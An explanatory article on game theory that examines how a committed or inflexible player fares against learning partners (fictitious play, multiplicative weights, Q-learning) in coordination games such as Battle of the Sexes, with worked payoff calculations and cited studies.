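# Commitment and inflexibility against learning agents in coordination games

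## What are coordination games, learning agents and commitment?

A coordination game is a situation in which people do better by making matching choices than by making different ones. Examples include two friends who want to spend the evening together and two firms whose machines have to work with each other. The players may still disagree about how to match, as when one friend likes boxing and the other likes ballet. Suppose the friends face this choice every week. The first always goes to the boxing, whatever the other does, while the second pays attention to how past evenings turned out. After a few evenings alone at the ballet, the second friend will probably start going to the boxing. Economists and computer scientists study this as an interaction between a committed player, whose policy does not change in response to what the partner does, and a learner, who changes its actions by a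 rule that uses past actions or payoffs.

### The running example: Battle of the Sexes

The boxing and the ballet come from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who introduced the game in 1957 with a story about a couple planning an evening out. Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa (2025), in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game*, point out that the original numbers never quite fitted the story. The man supposedly prefers the fight, yet once he is alone his payoff is the same at either event. Robert Aumann's version of 1974 keeps that simplification and has easier numbers. Call the two actions A and B:

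| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. The row player prefers to match on A, the column player prefers to match on B, and both prefer either match to a mismatch.

A strategy is a rule for choosing an action. In a single play, it can be as simple as "play A" or it can be a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given what a player expects the other to do. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

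Battle of the Sexes has three Nash equilibria, and two of them are easy to spot. If both players choose A, row already has the best payoff in the table, and column would drop from 1 to 0 by switching. If both choose B, the same holds with the roles reversed.

Nash observed that in equilibrium a player gives positive probability only to actions that are optimal against the other's strategy. In the mixed equilibrium, row must therefore expect the same payoff from A and B. Let *q* be the probability that column plays A. Row then expects 2*q* from A and 1 − *q* from B, and these are equal when *q* = 1/3. Let *p* be the probability that row plays A. Column expects *p* from A and 2(1 − *p*) from B, which are equal when *p* = 2/3. So each player plays its own preferred action with probability 2/3.

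Both players do poorly this way. They match on A with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and on B with the same probability, so they coordinate only 4/9 of the time. Each earns 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3 on average. Most of the mismatches happen because both players hold out, which means playing one's preferred action although the partner currently does not match it. In those cases, either player would have done better by giving way, since the less favoured side of a match still gets 1.

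The algebra also shows that column should play B as long as it thinks the chance of row playing A is below 2/3, and switch to A once it thinks the chance is higher. If row plays A every round and column bases its estimate on row's past play, that estimate will eventually rise above 2/3. Column then accommodates, meaning that it settles on the action that is best for itself given what the committed player does.

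Because the game has three equilibria, the theory does not predict what will happen. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that the usual defence of Nash equilibrium does not fill this gap. The defence is that players could not all believe any other prediction, since at least one of them would then want to do something else. This rules out non-equilibria but gives no way to choose among the equilibria. Thomas Schelling suggested that anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and so to play it. They could also toss a coin to choose between the two matches, or take turns between them (alternation), and average 1.5 each. These solutions need both players to go along with them. Commitment is cruder, but one player can attempt it alone.

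### Chicken and the assurance game

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Chicken is strictly an anti-coordination game, because each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each swerves half the time and expects 2.25. Commitment determines who yields, and yielding is worse relative to the alternatives than in Battle of the Sexes, where a player who accommodates gets 1, more than the 2/3 from mixing. In Chicken, the player who accommodates gets 1.5, which is less than the mixed equilibrium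 offers and half of what each would get if both swerved. But mutual swerving is unstable, because a driver who is sure the other will swerve gains half a point by going straight.

How much players can lose by failing to coordinate depends on the payoffs. Myerson describes a close relative of Chicken in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99, and if both claim it, they clash and each loses 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims it 99% of the time and has an expected payoff of zero, so they lose the whole value of the asset to clashes. If one of them is bound to claim it and the other knows this, the asset at least goes to one of them.

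In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, both players prefer the same outcome, but each needs to trust the other to aim for it. In Littman and Stone's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Cooperating is the better choice only if a player thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Myerson imagines two islands with the same resources and equally rational people. By habit, people on one island play the good equilibrium and people on the other play the bad one. Anyone on the poor island who behaves as people do on the rich one ends up worse off.

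That is true of a single encounter with someone who expects the worst. Against a partner who learns, a player who always cooperates loses at first, but the partner eventually learns to cooperate too, and both then get the best payoff in the game. Neither player gets a better deal than the other, so commitment affects only whether they reach that outcome. Battle of the Sexes lies between the two games because commitment can help both players avoid mismatching but also determines who gets the larger share.

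### Three things that "commitment" can mean

The word covers at least three different situations, and a result about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

In the classic case a player makes a binding move and lets the partner know about it before the partner chooses. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Any price above $16,000 now costs the buyer more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet achieves nothing if the seller has not heard of it. Luce and Raiffa saw the same thing in their own game: if the man announces that he is going to the fight and the woman believes him, her best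 choice is to go too. (They also warned that an arrogant announcement might breed resentment, and so change the payoffs.)

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. He distinguishes a commitment, which fixes what a player will do, from a threat, which fixes how a player will react. A player's Stackelberg value is the most they can get by committing first to a strategy that the other player observes and best responds to. For the row player in Battle of the Sexes, it is 2.

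A player can also commit by repeating the same action without announcing anything, which leaves the partner with only the record of play to go on. The simplest example is Littman and Stone's program Bully, which works out which action would give it the highest payoff if the partner played a best response, then plays that action in every round. As the row player in Battle of the Sexes, it would play A forever. The partner has weaker evidence of commitment than in the house sale, because ten A's in a row could come from a player who will never switch or from one who plans to give up in round eleven. The committed player also earns 0 in every mismatched round while it builds this record.

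However, the partner does not need to understand the commitment. Schelling's buyer succeeds by changing what the seller expects, but a learner that only tracks what its own actions have earned can learn to choose A without forming any view of the other player.

A player can also be inflexible without choosing to be. A person may not notice what the partner is doing, or may be obstinate by temperament, and a program may have no way to revise its policy. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated something close to this. One of their agents, meant to represent a well-informed human player, computes an action from the payoff table by essentially the same rule as Bully and ignores how earlier rounds went. In Battle of the Sexes, it got its preferred outcome against every learner in the runs where the learners did not condition their play on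 earlier rounds. When two such agents played each other, both held out for the entire run and earned nothing, and in Chicken they crashed repeatedly.

Schelling thought that unchosen stubbornness could be an asset. A sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as somebody who really is. He suggested that genuine ignorance or obstinacy may be the best protection against a threat, though both sides lose if the other party goes ahead anyway. He also admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic on purpose. To the partner, a deliberate policy of always playing A looks the same as an inability to play anything else. The difference appears when the policy starts to fail, because a player who chose to be inflexible can usually stop.

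### Learners, and why a fixed partner suits them

A learner is any player with a rule that turns the history of play into its next action. The rule might use the partner's past actions, the learner's own past payoffs, or both. It might give recent rounds extra weight, or occasionally try an action at random. Under many simple rules, the learner looks for whatever would give it the highest payoff if its own behaviour had no effect on the partner. Littman and Stone state this assumption explicitly and call such players followers.

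The assumption is true against a fixed partner. If row always plays A, column always gets 1 for playing A and 0 for playing B, and these payoffs stay the same while column learns them. Any rule that tries both actions often enough and then favours the better one will end up playing A. Learning takes longer against a partner who mixes in fixed proportions, because the learner has to average over many rounds, but each action's average payoff still stays the same. Q-learning, a standard rule that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, is guaranteed to find the best reply to a fixed opponent.

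The guarantee no longer holds when both players learn, because each player's choices change how much the other's choices pay off. In the assurance game, Littman and Stone found that two simple Q-learners averaged only 1.43 over 100 runs. Results varied widely because some pairs settled on the good equilibrium and others on the bad one. A partner that always cooperated averaged 2.85 against the same kind of learner.

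*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example of how learning about a learner goes wrong. Suppose Alice's partner, Bob, always matches whichever of her two actions she has played more often so far. Alice plays the first action for 1,000 rounds, then tries the second for 500 to see what it is worth. She earns nothing in those 500 rounds because Bob is still matching the first action. Had she continued past 1,000 rounds, Bob would have switched and she would have earned the full payoff from then on. The longer she has played the first action, the longer she has to play the second to find out what it is worth.

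They also prove that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to do as well as the best fixed choice against every adaptive partner, even if the partner is certain to cooperate eventually with some fixed choice. For each algorithm, the proof constructs a partner that defeats it, so this worst-case result does not imply that ordinary pairs of learners usually fail. Guarantees also exist for some partners who do react, such as those who respond only to the last few rounds. Still, most methods for learning to cooperate assume either that the partner's behaviour is stationary or something quite specific about how the partner learns, and a player who never changes satisfies the first assumption exactly.

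By doing what its rule is designed to do, the learner earns as much as anyone could against a committed partner, and it also gives that partner the better outcome.

An extra option can't harm a person who decides alone and chooses well, because they can ignore it. In Battle of the Sexes, however, row can benefit from losing an option. If row can't play B, column's best response is A, which gives row 2 and column 1, even though column can still choose either action. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He had in mind negotiators, who can see that the other side has bound itself and resent it. A learner may not see that the other player has limited its own options, but that player can still end up with more.

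## Why does a binding commitment help in a single play?

Suppose two people would each rather give way than fail to agree. Each would concede if sure that the other wouldn't, so each has to guess what the other is guessing, and this guessing has no natural stopping point. Schelling looked for tactics to resolve this, above all voluntarily and irreversibly giving up some of one's own freedom of choice.

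### Lowering one's own payoffs

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling treats commitments, threats and promises as the same operation, in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of its own payoffs. He demonstrates this with a game that has much the same conflict as Battle of the Sexes.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays i** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

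Column moves first and row sees the move. Column picks I, row's best reply is i, and row gets 2. Now suppose that before column moves, row attaches a penalty of 5 to its own action i. Row's payoffs from i fall to −3 and −4, so it will play ii whatever column does. Column can then get 1 from I or 2 from II, so it picks II and row gets 5. Row does better even though the penalty only lowered its payoffs, and it never incurs the penalty because it never plays i.

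In the running example, where both players choose at once, row needs a penalty of more than 1 on B. With a penalty of *k*, matching on B gives row 1 − *k*, while playing A against B gives 0. Once *k* is above 1, A is better for row whatever column does. With a smaller penalty, row's best reply to B is still B, so column can still insist on B. Schelling notes that a penalty too small to change what a player would do is just a loss, and a sensible player won't take it on.

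The penalty also simplifies column's problem, which shrinks from outguessing another person to picking the larger of two numbers.

### The Stackelberg value

Heinrich von Stackelberg studied the same advantage in 1934, in a market where one of two firms sets its output first. Economists call the player who commits first the leader and the one who observes and best-responds the follower. Write *u*₁ for the leader's payoff and BR for the follower's set of best responses. If the leader can commit only to a single action *a*, its Stackelberg value is

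V(pure) = max over *a* of [ max over *b* in BR(*a*) of *u*₁(*a*, *b*) ].

If it can also commit to a mixed strategy *x*, the value is

V(mixed) = max over *x* of [ max over *b* in BR(*x*) of *u*₁(*x*, *b*) ].

The inner maximum reflects the convention that a follower who is indifferent between actions chooses the one the leader prefers. Without this convention, the leader may be able to keep improving its commitment slightly without ever reaching a best one.

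In the running example, suppose row commits to playing A with probability *p*. Column replies with A if *p* is at least 2/3, and row then earns 2*p*. If *p* is lower, column replies with B and row earns 1 − *p*. Row does best with *p* = 1, so both versions of the Stackelberg value are 2, and column gets 1.

Whether row's commitment hurts column depends on what would have happened without it. In the mixed equilibrium each player's expected payoff is 2/3, so if the pair would have played that way, the commitment raises row's payoff by 4/3 and column's by 1/3. Column is worse off only if the players would otherwise have matched on B or tossed a coin to choose between the two matches.

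### Does the leader always gain?

With two players, the leader can't do worse than in simultaneous play, provided that it can commit to mixed strategies. This is the main result of von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. They compare the leader's equilibrium payoffs with those it could get in the simultaneous game, both in Nash equilibria and in correlated equilibria, where a shared signal such as a coin toss tells each player what to do. As a set, the leader's payoffs are at least as high. (The phrase "as a set" matters for games with ties, where the follower's indifference can leave the leader with a range of possible payoffs.)

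Suppose the leader commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. If the follower might not, the leader can usually shift its probabilities very slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the reply the leader wants.

In a correlated equilibrium, a coin might decide whether both players play A or both play B, which gives row 1.5 on average. At least one of the instructions column might receive must give row that average or more. Here it is "play A", which comes with row playing A and gives row 2. Row can commit to what it would have played in that case, without using the coin.

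The result depends on the leader being able to commit to a mixed strategy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, point out that the best pure commitment may be worse for the leader than a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, row wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If row commits to heads, column shows tails and row loses 1, whereas committing to a fair toss gives row an expected payoff of 0, the same as in simultaneous play.

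In a constant-sum game, whatever the follower gains the leader loses, so the follower's best response is the one that hurts the leader most. The leader's best commitment therefore gives it at most the highest payoff it can guarantee, which is already its equilibrium payoff. Schelling contrasts players in pure conflict, who need to avoid being found out, with a player in a game like Battle of the Sexes, who may want the other to know exactly what it will do.

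In the assurance game, the Stackelberg value is 3 for either player, so it makes no difference which of them leads.

Partial commitments are less dependable. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, the leader can commit only to choosing from certain groups of its actions. For some groupings, it can earn less than its lowest payoff from simultaneous play. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions also fail with three or more players. One complication is that the followers then play a game among themselves, which may have several equilibria.

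### Does the commitment have to be binding?

In Battle of the Sexes, row has no reason to abandon its commitment once column has accommodated, because A is its best reply to A. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) generalizes this point. Outside a class of exceptional games, if the leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, that strategy and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, some other action would be better for the leader against that reply. The leader could then gain by committing to play that action with a probability too small to change what the follower does, so the original commitment would not have been the best one.

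In a coordination game, an announcement alone can be enough. Schelling describes a husband and wife arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner. The wife wins if she announces where she is going and hangs up. She has staked nothing on keeping her word, but if her husband believes her and goes there, she has no reason to go anywhere else. Hanging up stops him from making an announcement of his own.

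The row player would not gain by lying about her plan in a coordination game. If she means to play B, she wants the column player to expect B, since otherwise they won't match. In Chicken, however, even a driver who means to swerve does better if the other driver swerves too. He wants the other driver to believe he will go straight whatever he intends, so saying that he will proves little. The buyer in Schelling's house sale has the same problem if he says he won't pay $19,000, because he would rather pay that than lose a house worth $20,000 to him.

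Irreversibility matters in Battle of the Sexes if column refuses to move. Row would then rather switch to B, and column may hold out in the hope that row will. Schelling describes several ways a commitment can be undone. The seller of the house can offer the third party who holds the buyer's bet a small sum to release the buyer. The third party should accept, because the bet pays nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. Betting with a large number of people would make this harder. The other side can also give the committed player an excuse to concede, by arguing that a concession would be consistent with the original promise.

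Moving first without being seen does not give a player the benefit of commitment. Suppose row chooses at noon and column chooses at one o'clock, not knowing what row did. Column has the same information as if they had chosen at the same time, so the game has the same three equilibria. The order of moves can help row only if both players take it as a cue to match on A.

Giving up an outside option is more informative. Let row choose between a sure 1.5 and playing Battle of the Sexes. If column sees row turn down the 1.5, it can infer that row expects more, and only a match on A gives row more, so column should play A. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. A player assumes that the other's past choices were sensible and infers the plan behind them. This works only if the option row gives up is worth between 1 and 2, because turning down 0.8, for example, would also be consistent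 with planning to play B.

The same reasoning has a stranger consequence if row can publicly burn 0.5 of its own money before the game. Burning the money and then playing B would leave row with at most 0.5, but row can guarantee itself 2/3 without burning anything, by playing A a third of the time. So if column sees the money burn, it should expect A, and row can count on getting 1.5 by burning. Keeping the money and playing B pays at most 1, so row wouldn't do that either. Column should therefore expect A in both cases, and row gets 2 without burning anything.

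Few people would probably follow this chain to the end, and a learner that tracks only its own payoffs would not begin it. Column also has to see what row gave up. *A note on Bagwell's paradox and forward induction in three classic games* (2011) considers the outside option and the burnt money in light of a general problem about observing commitments.

### What if the follower dislikes giving in?

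The follower's best response depends on everything it cares about, which may include not being pushed around. Schelling acknowledges that an enraged seller might withhold the house out of spite. In the running example, suppose that resentment at accommodating a committed partner lowers column's payoff by *r*. Column still accommodates if *r* is below 1. If *r* is above 1, column prefers a mismatch and row's commitment earns nothing.

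Row might then pay column to give in. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's model, the leader can commit to an action and also promise payments that depend on the outcome. It must pay the difference between what the follower would get from its favourite reply and from the reply the leader wants. In Battle of the Sexes this difference is ordinarily zero, because column already wants to match. For a resentful column it is *r* − 1, which leaves row with 3 − *r*. If *r* is below 2, row does better this way than by giving way to B and getting 1.

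The follower also has to grasp the situation. Schelling's example is a parent who says "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" to a child who is crying too loudly to hear. (He suspects that children know this.)

### What if the follower may misread the leader's move?

In most models of commitment before the 1990s, the follower sees the leader's move perfectly. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that the leader's advantage disappears if there is even a slight chance that the follower sees the move incorrectly. The payoffs below come from an experiment based on a similar example in Huck and Müller (1998), *Perfect versus imperfect observability*.

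| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

C gives the leader a higher payoff than S whatever the follower does. If both choose at once, the only equilibrium is for both to play C, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's move first, the leader can play S and get 4.80.

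Now suppose that the follower receives a signal of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. The leader can't play S for certain in equilibrium, because the follower would dismiss any signal of C as an error and play S regardless, and the leader would then do better by playing C. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both to play C, with the follower ignoring the signal. Bagwell proved that, when the follower has a single best reply to each action, the pure equilibria of the noisy game are exactly those of the simultaneous game.

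This problem is less severe in Battle of the Sexes, because both players choosing A is already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But row is no longer guaranteed that outcome. If column sees row's move perfectly, its best reply to A is A. If column can misread the move, it can be so sure row will play B that it treats a signal of A as an error and plays B anyway, and row's best reply is then B. Both players choosing A therefore remains an equilibrium under noise, but both choosing B becomes one again.

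Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. His game also has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be a real C or a misread S, so the follower is indifferent. The follower responds to that signal with S about half the time, which keeps the leader indifferent too.

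Whether commitment keeps its value under imperfect observation depends on the model. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, in games without special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation always survives small noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) replaces the noise with a small cost of looking. In many standard games, the players' equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. A follower who is sure what the leader will do won't pay to check, and the leader can take advantage of that. But *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, a mixed equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment,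 at least in the kind of contest it studies.

Huck and Müller tested the question on 120 economics students, with 20 pairs at each of three levels of signal accuracy. The students played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. These are the numbers of leaders, out of 20, who chose S:

| Signal accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
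| 99% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 90% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

The lower two lines rose, but they should have fallen towards zero if Bagwell's pure equilibrium described how people behave. Noise discouraged leaders at first, especially when one signal in ten was wrong, but they became more willing to commit with experience. With perfect signals there was no such trend, and Huck and Müller suspect that the students had got bored. Only three of the 23 choices of C in that group came from leaders who had met a follower who refused to go along with S.

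The followers' behaviour explains the rise. In the last round with 90% accuracy, 12 of the 13 followers who received an S signal played S, and all seven who received a C signal played C. Against followers who always act on the signal, a leader expects 4.48 from S and 3.52 from C, so the leader gains from commitment despite the errors in the signal. The followers seem to have simply believed the signal, which isn't quite van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium either, because there they would sometimes answer a C signal with S.

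The experiment was small and did not use Battle of the Sexes. Its game is, if anything, a harder test, because a leader who plays S always has a reason to prefer C.

### Commitments that the follower has to estimate

A follower can't see a mixed strategy in a single action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld distinguish two cases. If the follower sees the leader's actual action before choosing, randomising doesn't help the leader, because the follower responds to that action. Randomising can help if the follower knows how often the leader plays each action but not which one it will play this time. Conitzer's *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) describes the standard application, in which an attacker watches a guard's patrols, learns how often each place is covered, and then strikes once.

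In Huck and Müller's game, the leader's best mixed commitment is to play S exactly half the time. The follower is then indifferent, and plays S if it breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader then earns 5.60, compared with 4.80 from always playing S. But the follower has to know that the probability is a half and not slightly less.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied followers who see a limited number of the leader's past actions, estimate the leader's strategy from the observed frequencies, and best-respond to that estimate. They proved that in most non-zero-sum games, even slight uncertainty reduces the value of a mixed Stackelberg commitment. The best mixed commitment usually lies on the edge of the region where the follower gives the desired reply, so a small error in the estimate can lead the follower to choose a different reply.

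Suppose such a follower has seen 11 rounds of Huck and Müller's game. If the leader plays S half the time, the follower has a 50% chance of having seen more C's than S's, in which case it will play C. The leader's expected payoff on the next round is then 4.00, less than if it had always played S. If the leader plays S three-quarters of the time, the chance that the follower has seen more C's than S's falls to about 3%, and the leader's expected payoff rises to 5.09.

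Muthukumar and Sahai propose a remedy of this kind, in which the leader moves its commitment slightly inside the region, giving up some payoff for a more reliable response. As the number of observations grows, the leader can move back towards the edge. After 101 rounds, it could play S about 62% of the time and expect a payoff of nearly 5.40. They also proved that a leader can gain at most a limited amount by keeping the follower confused.

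A committed player in Battle of the Sexes does not need this margin, because its best commitment is to play A every time, so any sample of its play contains only A's. However, Muthukumar and Sahai's follower assumes that the leader has committed to a strategy and only needs to estimate which one. A partner who has been told nothing may start out expecting B and take some time to change its mind.

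## How long does a learner take to give in, and when is the wait worth it?

If a partner has been told nothing, how long it takes to give in depends on its learning rule. Three of the most widely studied rules are fictitious play, multiplicative weights and Q-learning, which differ in what the learner needs to know and how much weight it gives to old experience. Below, row plays A in every round and column is the learner.

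### Fictitious play

A fictitious player counts the partner's past actions, treats the proportions as the partner's mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. George Brown proposed the rule in 1951. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), Brown meant it as a mental exercise that one player could do alone, hence the name. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead attributes the name to each player acting as if the others' strategies were fixed, which is a fiction when they are learning too.

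If column has seen A *a* times and B *b* times, it estimates the chance of A as *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is above 2/3 exactly when *a* is more than 2*b*. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule in terms of scores. Column adds up what each of its actions would have earned against everything row has done so far, then plays the action with the higher total. Every A from row adds 1 to column's score for A, and every B adds 2 to its score for B, so column needs to see two A's to offset each B.

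With no history at all, a single A is enough to bring column round. Any longer delay comes from what column believed at the start. The usual way to give a fictitious player a starting belief is to add imagined observations to its counts. Suppose column starts with ten imagined B's:

| Rounds of A seen | Estimate of A | Score for A | Score for B | Column's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | B |
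| 5 | 0.333 | 5 | 20 | B |
| 10 | 0.500 | 10 | 20 | B |
| 20 | 0.667 | 20 | 20 | B (a tie) |
| 21 | 0.677 | 21 | 20 | A |

Row earns 0 for 21 rounds and 2 in every round after that. If it had played B from the start, it would have earned 1 in every round. After *T* rounds the totals are 2(*T* − 21) and *T*, which are equal at *T* = 42, so holding out earns Row more only if the game lasts longer than 42 rounds.

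Row may also care less about later payoffs, so that a payoff one round later is worth *δ* times as much as the same payoff now. In a game with no fixed end, holding out is then worth 2*δ*²¹/(1 − *δ*) and yielding is worth 1/(1 − *δ*). Holding out is better if *δ*²¹ is above 1/2, which means *δ* is above about 0.967. If *δ* is the chance that the game continues for another round, a game at this threshold lasts about 31 rounds on average. Row can break even although this average is below the required 42 rounds, because the occasional very long game makes up for the many short ones.

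*Sophisticated experience weighted attraction learning* models people who teach their partners in much the same way. A farsighted player in the model forecasts how others will respond over several rounds and picks the plan with the highest discounted value.

A fictitious player plays B 21 times in a row and then switches to A for good. Until it switches, row can't tell it apart from a partner who will never move, so row may be tempted to give up early, which lengthens the wait. Suppose row plays A for 15 rounds, plays B for five, and then tries A again. Column's count of B's has risen from 10 to 15, so it now needs to see 16 more A's, instead of the six it would have needed if row had kept playing A.

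If row knows how column learns, its case for holding out gets stronger every round, because it can't recover the rounds it has already lost. If row knows the learning rule but not column's starting belief, it has to guess that belief. With 100 rounds to play, holding out is worthwhile if column starts with 24 imagined B's or fewer.

### Multiplicative weights

A multiplicative-weights learner gives each action a weight and chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, it lowers the weight of actions that would have done badly and leaves alone or raises the others. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, call it a soft version of fictitious play, because the learner favours the action with the better record without playing it every time. Their update is

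new weight = old weight × (1 − *η* × cost),

where *η* is the learning rate and the cost of an action lies between −1 and 1. In the running example, the cost can simply be 1 minus column's payoff. When row plays A, column's A then costs 0 and its B costs 1.

Take a learning rate of 0.1 and equal starting weights. The weight of A stays where it is, and the weight of B shrinks by a tenth each round. After *t* rounds, column plays B with probability

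0.9ᵗ / (1 + 0.9ᵗ).

The probability of a mismatch is 50% in the first round, about 26% after ten rounds, 11% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. Over all rounds, these probabilities add up to about 6.8 expected mismatches.

Arora and colleagues prove a general bound that gives nearly the same answer. Against a partner who always plays A, the learner's total expected loss is at most ln 2/*η*, or 6.9 here. In each mismatch, column earns exactly 1 less than it would have by playing A, so the number of lost rounds is also column's regret, meaning how much more it would have earned with the best single action in hindsight. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves guarantees for the whole class of learners that keep regret small relative to the number of rounds. Halving the learning rate *η* doubles Arora and colleagues' bound on the wait.

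Row gives up nothing by waiting for this learner. In the first round, column is as likely to play A as B, so row expects 1 from playing A and only 1/2 from playing B. Row's expected payoff from A then rises towards 2, while always playing B never earns it more than 1 a round. The seven lost rounds are a loss only compared with playing a partner who accommodates immediately.

The result changes if both players have already played B for ten rounds, with column using the same update. Column's weight on B is then about 7.4 times its weight on A, and row can expect to lose 20.7 rounds, almost exactly as many as against the fictitious player. Row breaks even a little sooner, just before round 40, because column plays A in some of the early rounds. Row can also see column playing A more often over time, which it would never see with a fictitious player.

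### Q-learning

Both rules so far require column to know what A would have earned in rounds when it played B. A Q-learner manages without this information. It keeps one running estimate, *Q*, for each action and updates only the estimate for the action it has just played:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (payoff − old *Q*).

The step size *α* determines how far each new payoff moves the estimate. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) combine this rule with softmax choice, in which the learner plays each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*τ*). When the temperature *τ* is low, the learner nearly always plays the action with the higher estimate. Their simulations use *α* = 0.05 and *τ* = 0.01, with both estimates starting at 0.

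With those settings, a new Q-learner gives in almost immediately. It chooses at random until it first plays A, which takes two rounds on average. Its estimate for A then rises to 0.05, and this small lead makes it play A more than 99% of the time. On average, Row loses about one round.

A Q-learner that has matched on B for a long time is much slower to give in. Its estimate for B is close to 2 and its estimate for A is 0. Each time it plays B against row's A, it earns nothing and its estimate for B falls by 5%. Its estimate for A stays at 0 because column isn't playing A. Column is unlikely to try A by accident until the two estimates are nearly level. This takes about 88 rounds on average, so row needs about 176 rounds to break even.

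Without that element of chance, column would never give in. A purely greedy Q-learner always plays the action with the higher estimate. Its estimate for B shrinks towards 0 but never reaches it, so it stays above the estimate for A, and column plays B forever, earning nothing. A common way to make the learner experiment is *ε*-greedy play, in which it picks an action at random in a small fraction of rounds. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) uses this as its example. A Q-learner that chooses at random in one round out of ten would give in after roughly 60 rounds, but it would still play B in about 5% of rounds afterwards, leaving row with an average payoff of 1.9.

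### How much the past weighs

The length of a run of matches on B affects the three learners very differently. The table gives the expected number of rounds that row loses when it switches to A after such a run, with the settings above.

| Earlier rounds of B | Fictitious play | Multiplicative weights | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 21 | 21 | 70 |
| 100 | 201 | 191 | 88 |
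| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,905 | 88 |

A fictitious player gives every past round the same weight, so a longer history always means a longer wait. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that in games where both players receive the same payoffs, a fictitious player will eventually give in to any action its partner sticks to, whatever happened before. It will also give in to a row player who always plays A in Battle of the Sexes. But the game may end before it does. After 1,000 rounds of B, row would need about 4,000 more rounds to come out ahead.

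The Q-learner's wait levels off at 88 rounds because its estimate for B can't go above 2, however many times it has earned 2. It gives in more slowly than the others after a short history and far more quickly after a long one.

Ahmadi and colleagues study fictitious players with limited memory, who count only their partner's last *m* actions. If column remembers ten rounds, all of them B's, each new A replaces an old B, so column switches to A after seven rounds instead of 21. In general, it needs to see A in just over two-thirds of the rounds it remembers. It changes back just as quickly, returning to B if row lapses and plays B in four of the last ten rounds.

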